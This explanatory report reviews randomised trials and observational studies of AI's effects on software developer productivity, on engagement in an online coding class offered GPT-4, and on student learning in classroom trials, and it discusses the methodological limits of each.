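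The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. In the 74 screen recordings that the researchers analysed in detail, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. Checking and cleaning up took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

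The developers were free not to use AI, so unreliable tools alone would not have slowed them down if they had known when to avoid them. They may have kept using AI when it slowed them down because they were too optimistic about how much it would help. Or they may not have minded being slower because the work was easier, as some of them said. The researchers could not tell how much this mattered.

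Several simpler explanations for the slowdown look less likely. The developers mostly used leading models of the time, and those working in an editor similar to their usual one still slowed down. They also did not get noticeably faster over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. AI may have led them to do more than the task required, but the evidence is mixed. When AI was allowed, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take, but those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others.

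The 19% slowdown has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the gains in the earlier studies, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The developers' familiarity with their projects may explain much of it, but METR's trial had no newcomers to the same projects for comparison.

### Why the follow-up could not settle the matter

METR began a second trial, covering more than 800 tasks, in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming more common. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data were an unreliable guide to the effect of current tools.

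| Trial | Estimated change in time with AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up: 10 returning developers | -18% | -38% to +9% |
| Follow-up: 47 new developers | -4% | -15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the follow-up point to a gain, but both margins of error include zero. A bigger problem is that the trial probably missed the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had trouble recruiting and keeping developers because more of them refused to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

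An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours without AI. With AI, 60 of them take 5% less time and the other 40 take 60% less.

| Tasks the developer submits | Average time saved with AI |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 27% |
| The 60 with small savings and 20 of the others | 19% |
| Only the 60 with small savings | 5% |

Random assignment can't fix this, because the developer removes the tasks beforehand. Researchers would get a fair estimate for the submitted tasks but would understate how much AI helps with the developer's work as a whole. The same happens when the people who gain most from AI decline to take part.

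Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning they couldn't use AI on them, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Losing these tasks could make working without AI look faster than it was. Microsoft had earlier faced a similar problem in its trial of Copilot, which it ended ahead of schedule in April 2023 because programmers in the control group wanted the tool.

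Agents also made time harder to measure. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes giving instructions, works on something else for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, AI saved either nothing or two thirds of the time, depending on which figure the developer reports.

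METR thinks that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a time saving of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour. To favour a large effect, TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%. The true figure could still be higher if developers held back tasks with bigger gains than any they submitted.

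### Much more code, somewhat more software

Even a reliable measure of speed on individual tasks would not show how much more software people produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied this with data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed. The table shows the combined effect of adopting code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

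| Measure of output | Output after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

As Demirer told MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, developers report doing a day's work in minutes. But they released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. If code increases by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage increases by a factor of

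[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on code rather than human effort, and ρ measures how easily more code can replace that effort. The researchers' estimates imply that ρ is about -3, so more code replaces very little human effort. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even unlimited code would raise it by no more than that, because people can review only so much.

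Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as a busy project began, which would exaggerate the effects. The researchers found no sign that adopters' output was following a different trend before adoption. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because one can contain far more than another. But data from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge, while total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people have not found them yet.

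Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. They compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all, using records up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of completed work items did not rise significantly, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. The increase in code is far smaller than on GitHub, partly because the firm averages include people who rarely or never used the tools.

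### Measuring the effect when everyone uses AI

Researchers have turned to other kinds of evidence because it has become harder to find people willing to join control groups. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 as of March 2025 and by 2 as of March 2026. Around the earlier date, however, METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among a different group. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates in the survey, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such estimates can be.

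Records of people's work with agents have a different weakness. They can overstate the time saved, partly because people with an agent may take on work that they would never have done by hand. If someone uses an agent to build a chart in 10 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand, they have saved that time only if they would have made the chart anyway. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a loose upper limit on the real gain.

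In November 2026, METR tried an experiment in which everyone used AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make an AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could hold back tasks that suited AI best. Counting only active time also avoids the question of how to treat the minutes when an agent works alone. But this was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

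Bennett (2026) registered a larger test in August, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*. Programmers at a firm in India would work through 14 fixed tasks in one day with different levels of AI help. The same AI models would also attempt every task alone, so the researchers could check whether the programmers improve the AI's work or make it worse.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity, a much smaller gain than the increase in code.

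*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR later estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't fully check these figures because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

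## What happened when a large online coding class was offered GPT-4?

In spring 2023, beginners in a free online programming class were less likely to take an optional exam if their teachers had offered them GPT-4. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from a randomised trial with 5,831 students in 146 countries. Only about one in seven students offered GPT-4 used it, so the offer itself probably affected some who never used it. The paper also estimates that GPT-4 raised its users' exam scores, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

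### How the trial worked

The class was Code in Place, Stanford University's six-week introduction to Python programming. Students watched lectures, did weekly homework and joined weekly classes with a human teacher, called "sections". Because students could stop at any time, their homework, attendance and exam participation are good measures of how much effort they chose to put in.

Of the 8,762 students enrolled when the course began on 24 April 2023, Nie and colleagues included in the experiment the 5,831 who had finished all of the first week's assignments. They randomly chose 3,581 to get access to GPT-4 at the start of week 4, through an email and a new button on the course home page. The other 2,250 got neither the email nor the button.

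The chat window looked much like ChatGPT. The researchers put the homework assignments into GPT-4's instructions so that it would not easily give away solutions, though they did little to test whether students could get around this. Three quarters of the treatment group also saw suggested questions about coding, learning resources or emotional support. The suggestions changed what students talked about but not how they did in the course.

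Before entering the chat, students saw a page of rules and advice. They could ask GPT-4 to explain a line of code but not to solve a weekly task, and staff could read every conversation. The page listed instant help and practice with tools that might soon be standard for programmers as benefits. It also warned that relying on GPT-4 could make programming harder to learn, that its answers were sometimes wrong, and that it might give "harmful or unsettling responses". Students were to use it at their own risk.

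Nine days later, everyone could take an exam with five coding problems. It was designed to take 50 minutes, but the instructions allowed three hours. Students got feedback but no official score, and the certificate recorded only that they had attempted it.

### Less homework and fewer exams

By the time of the exam, 510 of the students offered the course's GPT-4 (14.2%) had used it. The table shows the effect of the offer.

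| Activity | With the offer | Without the offer | Difference in points | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat the optional exam | 44.1% | 48.4% | -4.3 | -6.9 to -1.7 |
| Completed the week 6 homework | 45.2% | 49.8% | -4.6 | -7.2 to -1.9 |
| Attended the week 6 section | 58.8% | 61.6% | -2.8 | -5.4 to -0.3 |

The two groups had completed homework at similar rates before the offer. The fall surprised the researchers because earlier experiments in the same course had advertised new features in the same way, and all had raised engagement. An unwanted email is therefore unlikely to explain the fall on its own.

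Nie and colleagues ran 15 statistical tests. Even if the offer had no effect on anything, there would be a 54% chance that at least one test would pass the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests were independent. To guard against this, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect) by the number of tests. The exam's p-value rose from 0.001 to 0.02, which is still below 0.05, and the homework result also passed. The fall in section attendance did not pass, although its margin of error in the table excludes zero. The correction is strict, so the fall may well be real.

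The pattern was the opposite in 16 countries, including Haiti, Nigeria and Afghanistan, that score low on the United Nations' Human Development Index, a measure of health, education and living standards. There, 42.3% of students with the offer sat the exam, compared with 27.5% of those without it. But only 180 students lived in these countries, 111 with the offer and 69 without. The p-value was 0.045, and multiplying it by 15 gives about 0.68, which is far from significant. Of the 69 students without the offer, 19 sat the exam. If six more had done so, the gap would have shrunk from 15 percentage points to 6.

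The offer's effect may also have depended on prior programming experience. Among students who had done a little programming before, those who got the offer were 7.5 percentage points less likely to sit the exam, and this result holds after the correction. Exam participation fell by about 3 points among students with less experience and 2 points among those with more. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could explain the differences between these groups, so the trial is only weak evidence that the offer discouraged some kinds of student more than others.

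### Did the offer affect students who never used GPT-4?

Among students offered GPT-4, 62.4% of those who used it sat the exam, compared with 41.1% of those who did not. This gap may not mean that GPT-4 made students keener, because the users were already somewhat more active and had attended slightly more sections before the offer.

If the offer affected only the people who used GPT-4, they would account for the whole fall of 4.3 points. They made up 14.2% of the group, so using GPT-4 would have reduced their exam participation by 4.3 ÷ 0.142, or about 30 points. Since 62.4% of them sat the exam, about 93% would have done so without GPT-4. The table compares this with two other possibilities, each of which produces the 48.4% observed in the control group.

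| Who the offer affected | Users' participation without the offer | Non-users' participation without the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Only users | 93% | 41% |
| Everyone, equally | 67% | 45% |
| Only non-users | 62% | 46% |

It is hard to believe that 93% of any large group in this class would have taken an optional exam. In the control group, even students over 40, the age group most likely to take it, reached only 58%. The other two rows don't assume such a high rate, so the offer probably put some people who never used GPT-4 off taking the exam. The margin of error leaves some doubt. If the true fall were only 1.7 points, the same calculation would give a 12-point fall among users and imply that 74% of them would have taken the exam without GPT-4, which is high but possible.

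The result from the low-development countries is even harder to attribute to the use of GPT-4. A rise of 14.8 percentage points among 111 students means about 16 more people took the exam, but only 16 of the 111 used GPT-4. Use alone could explain the rise only if every one of those 16 took the exam because of GPT-4. Either the offer also encouraged students who didn't use GPT-4 or, more likely given the small numbers, much of the difference was due to chance.

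### Where the 6.8-point exam gain comes from

Nie and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 raised its users' exam scores by 6.8 points out of 100. They had scores only for the 2,668 students who chose to take the exam, so they had to make assumptions about the rest.

1. They compared the students who sat the exam. Those with the offer averaged 87.0 and those without it 86.1, a difference of 0.9 points.
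2. They filled in the missing scores. A statistical model used what was known about each student before the offer, such as age, coding experience and early attendance, to predict the score of everyone who had skipped the exam. This reduced the effect of the offer to 0.67 points.
3. They converted the effect of the offer into an effect on adopters, which in the simplest case means dividing by take-up.

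However, dividing 0.67 by 0.142 gives 4.7 points, and the researchers do not explain why their figure is 6.86. The numbers agree without the second step. Users made up about 20% of the treatment-group students who sat the exam, and 0.91 ÷ 0.20 is about 4.5, the same as the paper's alternative estimate. Both estimates are imprecise, with a 90% margin of error from 0.3 to 14.1 points for the larger and from -0.3 to 9.7 for the smaller. The larger estimate is not significant after the correction for 15 tests.

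Some of the assumptions behind the division are safe, because the offer was made at random, it clearly increased use, and nobody in the control group could open the course's GPT-4. The assumption that the offer changed scores only through use is harder to defend. If the offer led some students who never used GPT-4 to skip homework, they may have learned less too.

Nie and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable. On the exam, non-users in the treatment group averaged 86.6 and the whole control group averaged 86.1, which was not a significant difference. But the two groups are not comparable, because the control group includes people who would have used GPT-4 if they had been able to.

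Given the exam averages, the assumption also implies that users would have scored only about 84 without GPT-4, less than the non-users' 86.6. That seems unlikely, because users attended more sections and had done slightly better than non-users on a coding exercise when they applied. It could still be true if struggling students were more likely to seek help.

The missing scores are a bigger problem. The second step assumes that students who skipped the exam would have scored the same as students with similar backgrounds who sat it. Among those who sat it, the model explained only about 4% of the variation in scores, so it had little information with which to correct for differences between students who sat the exam and those who skipped it.

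A change in who sat the exam could produce the whole difference between the groups. If the control group had participated at the treatment group's rate, about 97 fewer of its students would have sat the exam. If those 97 averaged 77 points and the other 992 averaged 87, the control group's average would be the observed 86.1, even if GPT-4 had no effect on learning. A score of 77 is only about half a standard deviation below average, and it would not be surprising if the offer of GPT-4 had mostly deterred weaker students from taking the exam.

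The exam was also a poor measure of learning. Half of the students in each group scored about 96 or more, so many had almost no room to improve. Staff found no exam questions in the course's GPT-4 conversations, but they could not check whether anyone had used ChatGPT elsewhere. The score gain is a reason to run a better experiment, in which everyone takes the exam without a chatbot.

### Why might an offer discourage students?

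Nie and colleagues suggest several explanations but did not test any of them experimentally. One is that GPT-4 made students doubt that learning to code would help them get a job, a reason 47% of the class had given for enrolling. Participation fell by about 6 points among students aged 23 to 40, 1 point among younger students and 4 points among older ones. This fits the explanation, but the differences between age groups could easily be due to chance.

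The researchers also note that, among students offered GPT-4, 43.4% of those who wanted a programming job sat the exam, compared with 44.7% of the others. This is weak evidence about the effect of GPT-4, because the same gap may have existed in the control group. A proper test would compare the offer's effect on students who wanted a programming job with its effect on the others.

Another explanation is distrust of AI. Some students told staff that they worried about privacy, wrong answers or the role of AI in society. A class built around human teachers may attract people who particularly dislike the use of AI in teaching. In an Ipsos survey from the same year, people in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich ones did, which matches the order of the effects in Code in Place. But part of that match depends on the 180 students from low-development countries.

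Students may also have been discouraged that GPT-4 could easily do what they found hard. Or they may have left to learn directly from ChatGPT, and could have been learning as much as before, or more. Only about 2% of students who answered a survey said they had used ChatGPT outside the class, which counts against this second explanation, but the survey may have missed the students who left.

If the offer affected non-users, a brief message must have been enough. About 78% of the treatment group opened the email, but only 15% clicked its link, so most students probably never saw the warnings on the page before the chat. The researchers also tried a more positive and a more cautious version of that page and found no significant difference in later engagement. An email announcing GPT-4 could trigger fears about jobs, distrust or discouragement, so these explanations fit the results better than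 anything that happened during the chats.

A trial with three groups could separate the effect of hearing about GPT-4 from the effect of having access to it. One group would get access and an email about GPT-4, another a similar email without access, and the third an email about something else.

### How many students use an optional chatbot?

Take-up of 14% was not unusual for Code in Place. Another optional tool, which gave feedback on programming style and also reached students by email, had a take-up of 7%. But the students offered GPT-4 had only nine days before the exam, and chatbots were still new to many of them.

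In *Experiences from Integrating Large Language Model Chatbots into the Classroom*, Hellas, Leinonen and Leppänen (2024) report on adding GPT-4 to the online materials of three courses at Aalto University in Finland for the whole autumn 2023 term. Students could open it from every page, and it had no instructions to hold back answers, but the rules forbade using it to complete assignments. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) studied a version of ChatGPT with materials from an econometrics course in Chile. All students could use it in the second half of 2025, and a random third received three emails promoting it before the midterm exam.

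| Course | Share who used the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Code in Place, 2023 | 14% |
| Finland, designing apps for different devices, 2023 | 22% |
| Finland, web development, 2023 | 24% |
| Finland, software engineering with language models, 2023 | 98% |
| Chile, econometrics without promotional emails, 2025 | 51% |
| Chile, econometrics with promotional emails, 2025 | 62% |

The course with 98% take-up taught working software engineers how to use language models, and some of its exercises explicitly allowed use of the chatbot. In the other two Finnish courses the chatbot was an extra, and the students who used it in the app-design course sent only about four messages each all term. Across the three courses, 18 of the 214 students in the analysis sent over half of the messages. Two of the courses taught very new software that GPT-4 had little information about, which probably made the chatbot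 less useful.

Hellas and colleagues saw no clear change in how often students asked human staff for help or came to computer labs. But they had no control group, and a fall as small as the one in Code in Place would have been hard to notice. Students with more prior experience of language models sent fewer messages, perhaps because they had their own accounts elsewhere. A course's chatbot can therefore look unpopular even when students use AI a lot.

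Many students in other courses also used their chatbot only lightly. Henley reports that in a 12-week trial of CodeAid, a programming assistant that avoids giving direct solutions, 160 of 300 students used it fewer than 10 times and 62 used it more than 30 times. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming*, Valle Torre, Specht and Oertel (2026) found that a Dutch secondary-school class of 19 used an assistant based on Llama 3.1 less after the novelty wore off.

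Supervision does not necessarily get pupils to use an AI tutor much. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) covers two trials in which young children were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for an hour a week. Those working alone averaged about two minutes a week in an after-school programme and five in class. A human helper added one to four minutes. Pupils who logged on tended to be stronger readers already. Khan Academy's founder has also said that pupils did not engage much with its AI tutor.

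### Has anyone found the same fall in participation?

No one seems to have repeated the Code in Place trial exactly. The experiment in Chile comes close to testing promotion alone, because students who received no emails could also use the chatbot. The emails did not change midterm scores, and the share of enrolled students who entered the exam sample was 0.9 percentage points higher in the group that received them. But the margin of error runs from about -8 to +10 points, so the trial could not have detected a fall of 4 points. Students also needed to pass the course to continue their degree, which gave them a much stronger reason to sit the exam than Code in Place students had.

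The closest thing to a replication is a trial at the University of Maryland with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Liu, Sweet and colleagues compared sections of the same course with and without an AI tutor in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Access reduced participation on the university's online learning platform by 0.90 standard deviations and final grades by 0.37. Students may have done some of their studying with the tutor instead of on the platform, so the first figure may overstate the fall in effort. The lower grades suggest that this shift did not help them. With only 30 instructors, differences in teaching could also have affected the results.

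Another large trial found no detectable change in engagement. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in a trial where teachers designed AI tools for their own classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Measures of engagement included attendance, homework and time spent online. The estimated effect on engagement was -0.07 SD, with a margin of error from -0.35 to 0.20.

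The results are easier to reconcile when Code in Place's is also expressed in standard deviations (SD). When about half of a group does something, the SD is close to 50 percentage points, so a fall of 4.3 points is about 0.09 SD. That is a tenth of the Maryland effect and almost the same as the estimate from the 19 universities. Li and colleagues therefore provide evidence against a fall as large as Maryland's, but not against one as small as Code in Place's. The size of the effect may depend on how teachers build the chatbot into their courses, but the trials differed in too many other ways to show this.

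An announcement about a chatbot may also have less effect on students who already use one. By the end of the Chilean course in 2025, about 95% of students were using some AI tool to study, whether or not they had been emailed about the course's own chatbot. Most of them would probably have learned little from a message that AI could help with coursework.

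## Do students learn more or less in controlled trials?

In autumn 2023, Turkish high-school students with a plain GPT-4 chat scored 48% higher than the control group on maths practice problems, then 17% lower on an exam they took without it. In spring 2025, US undergraduates who could use ChatGPT to study a new topic did better on a test than those who could not, and probably still did a week later. Unlike in Code in Place, students in these trials could not skip the test, so the results are much better evidence about learning.

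A score earned with a chatbot measures what the person and the chatbot can do together, so researchers need an unaided test to find out what the person has learned. A student who copies ten correct solutions gets full marks for practice, but may be less able to solve an eleventh problem alone than a student who struggled through five of the ten and got half marks.

### Maths practice in a Turkish high school

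Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested GPT-4 in maths lessons with nearly 1,000 students. They assigned about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 to a plain chatbot, a tutoring version or no chatbot. The school places students in ordinary classes at random, so each student's group was random too. The main analysis leaves out honours classes, which the school does not fill at random.

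Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice problems and the exam both counted towards students' grades, and outside graders marked them. The control group had textbooks and notes during practice, but no laptops.

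The table gives average scores out of 100. For the two chatbot groups, each score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect, which takes earlier grades into account.

| Part of the session | No chatbot | Plain chat | Tutoring version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Unaided exam | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

On the practice problems, the plain chat raised scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 5.4 points (17%, or 0.19 SD) lower than the control group, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 10 points lower. The tutoring group did about as well as the control group, and the margin of error excludes a gain of more than about 2 points, so the tutoring version taught students little or nothing extra.

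With both chatbots, weaker students also gained most in practice, which narrowed the gap between them and stronger students, but the gap in exam scores was no narrower than in the control group. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial did not measure what students remembered days or weeks later.

### Did students copy, or did GPT-4 mislead them?

The researchers gave the plain chat the practice problem and told it to tutor the student and follow the student's instructions carefully, so a student who asked for the answer usually got one. They told the tutoring version to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck before it helped. It could then explain a mistake or give a hint, starting with as little information as possible, but was told never to give the full solution.

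Teachers also supplied the tutoring version with correct solutions and common mistakes. For a problem that asked for a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, the chatbot was to first ask what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student said the slope was 2, it was to point out that the equation was not yet in a form that shows the slope, which is 2/3.

The tutoring version differed from the plain chat in two ways. It had the correct answers, and it withheld them from students. Without those answers, GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. For the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the researchers asked the plain chat for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time, made reasoning errors 42% of the time and arithmetic errors 8% of the time. The plain-chat group might have done worse on the exam because these errors misled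 them, or because they practised less by copying answers.

There is good evidence that many students using the plain chat copied its answers. Their most common message was a request for the answer, and few conversations contained only real attempts or questions. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered their practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although students who were following the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Students with the tutoring version sent more messages, spent 13% more time with it and increasingly tried to solve the problems themselves.

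Bastani and colleagues conclude that copying was the main cause of the lower exam scores, because GPT-4's reasoning errors on a practice problem had no significant effect on scores on the matching exam problem. But their estimate of that effect is imprecise. Their point estimates imply that the loss would have been about 3.5 points instead of 5.4 if GPT-4 had made no mistakes, and the 3.5-point loss is not statistically significant. The models of late 2026 would make far fewer errors on such problems, but this would also make copying more tempting.

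Students with the plain chat did not realize they had learned less than the control group, and those with the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

### Studying a new topic at Middlebury College

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the US up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and to write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got an introductory text and could search the web. A randomly chosen half could also use AI, and had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o open on their screens. About 66% of this group used it.

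Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, 205 of them returned to take a ten-question test and write a second essay, again without help. They had not known there would be more tests.

Contractor and Reyes have revised their results since July 2026. The table shows the effect of the offer in both versions.

| Outcome | July version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | +0.27 SD (p = 0.034) | +0.28 SD (p = 0.021) |
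| Test a week later | +0.27 SD (p = 0.027) | +0.21 SD (p = 0.068) |
| First essay, with AI allowed | +0.17 SD (p = 0.245) | +0.34 SD (p = 0.024) |
| Unaided essay a week later | +0.20 SD (p = 0.143) | +0.24 SD (p = 0.083) |

In the October version, students without AI got 56.3% of the first test right, and being offered AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points. A week later, students without AI got 50.0% right, and the offer raised scores by 3.9 points. Each gain is a little over a third of a question per student. The estimated effects on students who took up the offer are larger, at 0.41 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.30 after a week.

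Some of the immediate gain came from cheating. Students were not allowed to use outside help on the first test, but 1% of the control group later admitted doing so, and the share was 9.6 points higher in the AI group. Excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD, while excluding only those whom supervisors caught cuts it to 0.24 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimate that violations account for 17% to 22% of the gain. None of these corrections is fully reliable, because students who cheat may differ from others in ability, and some may not have admitted it.

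Nobody was caught cheating or admitted to it on the second test, a week later, so that test is a better measure of learning. But the margin of error for the gain runs from about zero to 0.44 standard deviations, so the test is only moderately good evidence that the gain lasted.

The essay results changed more between the July and October versions of the paper. In July, Contractor and Reyes concluded that AI barely changed the quality of the first essay and that style and relevance improved only a week later. In October, they reported better essays both times, with the clearest later gains in style and the use of evidence. The students had already written the essays in spring 2025, so the change must come mostly from how the researchers graded and analysed them. The October version leaves out 23 graders who failed a comprehension check, which may partly explain the change.

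The first essay is a poor measure of learning because ChatGPT wrote some of it. A detection program classified 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-written, and the share was 22 percentage points higher in the AI group. A week later, the difference had disappeared.

### Time, enjoyment and beliefs

Both groups studied for about 33 minutes on average. Students without AI spent 53% of that time writing and 44% reading and searching. The offer of AI shifted 4 to 5 percentage points from writing to reading and searching. It also raised enjoyment by 0.58 points from an average of 5.2 out of 10, though this was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063). Students with AI did not feel more effective or think they knew more about the topic.

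After the second test, students estimated how much AI had changed their score on it, or would have changed it if they had been allowed to use it. Those who had not been allowed AI expected a gain of 25.5 points, over six times the measured effect of 3.9. Those who had been allowed it estimated 3.0 points. Unlike the Turkish students, they were close to the measured effect on average, though individual students may still have misjudged how much AI had helped them. They still overestimated the effect on other students, whose scores they thought AI had raised by 11 points.

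### Explanations or finished essays

A research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted students by how they had used it. Of those who used ChatGPT, 61% only asked for explanations or feedback (which the paper calls augmentation), 9% only delegated the writing (automation) and 27% did both. The table shows how each group differed, in standard deviations (SDs), from all the students who were not allowed to use AI.

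| Type of use | Students | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Unaided essay a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-seeking | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Delegation | 7 | +0.29 | -0.24 | +1.50 | -0.14 |

Students who delegated the work to ChatGPT handed in much better first essays but had no advantage a week later. This is consistent with ChatGPT doing the work and the students learning little from it. But there were only seven of these students, and because they chose to delegate, they may have differed from the others to begin with.

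The result also depends on who sorts the conversations. In the July version, a language model sorted them and put 32% of users in the delegation group. This group scored 0.19 SD above the control group on the test a week later, whereas the smaller delegation group from the other sorting scored 0.24 SD below it. Neither difference is statistically significant. Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence on this question.

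### Why the results differ

The gap between a loss of 0.19 SD in Turkey and a gain of 0.28 SD at Middlebury is probably too large to be due to chance. The trials differed in many ways, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered, but the difference in task is probably one of the most important.

Contractor and Reyes describe a model in which a student divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, but writing also produces an essay that earns a reward. A chatbot that explains things makes each minute of research more productive. A chatbot that writes the essay gives the student much less reason to make an effort, because the student's own work no longer improves the essay. The net effect on learning depends on which effect is larger.

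In the lessons in Turkey, students studied mainly by solving problems, so those who copied the answers lost most of their practice. At Middlebury, a student could have ChatGPT write the essay and still learn the facts by reading. The Middlebury tests covered the essay's topic, whereas the exam in Turkey required students to solve the same kind of problems themselves. The chatbot also gave the students in Turkey wrong answers about half the time.

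Incentives also differed somewhat. Practice scores counted towards the Turkish students' grades, which gave them a reason to copy. But Middlebury students were also rewarded for good essays, with lottery tickets, and both groups had a reason to do well on the unaided test.

The fixed study time at Middlebury probably favoured AI, because students had little else to do with any minutes they saved and could use them to read. Contractor and Reyes point out that students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to finish sooner, and could then learn less overall even if they learn more per minute. This matters more over months of schooling than in one session.

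The Middlebury students also averaged about 20 years old, had high admissions-test scores and had volunteered for a study on learning. More than 80% of students at the college already used AI. Older and more experienced students may be better at getting explanations from a chatbot and more willing to read them. In the July version, the quarter of students with the lowest college grades gained 0.05 SD on the first test, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 SD in the other quarters. Each quarter had only about 50 students, so this is weak evidence that stronger students benefit more.

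### Averages across many trials

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies, including the Turkish one. They accepted only randomised experiments on students with at least 50 participants, a control group without AI and an unaided test. The average effect was 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29.

The average combines very different students, subjects and tools, as these examples from their list show.

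| Students and subject | AI | Effect on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish high-school students, maths | Plain GPT-4 chat | -0.19 SD |
| Students in Munich, programming | ChatGPT | -0.01 SD |
| Students in Nottingham, Esperanto | ChatGPT | +0.04 SD |
| Pupils in Sierra Leone, maths | Gemini in half of weekly lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Students in Berlin, economics | GPT-4 tutor based on the textbook | +0.34 SD |
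| Dental students in Wuhan, operating skills | ChatGPT-3.5 and videos | +0.67 SD |

Some of these students used the AI for under an hour and others for weeks. The margin of error covers only uncertainty about the average, so a single school's result could fall outside it. A school that gives its pupils an off-the-shelf chatbot can't assume a gain of 0.19 SD, since some of the pooled studies tested such chatbots and found no gain or a loss.

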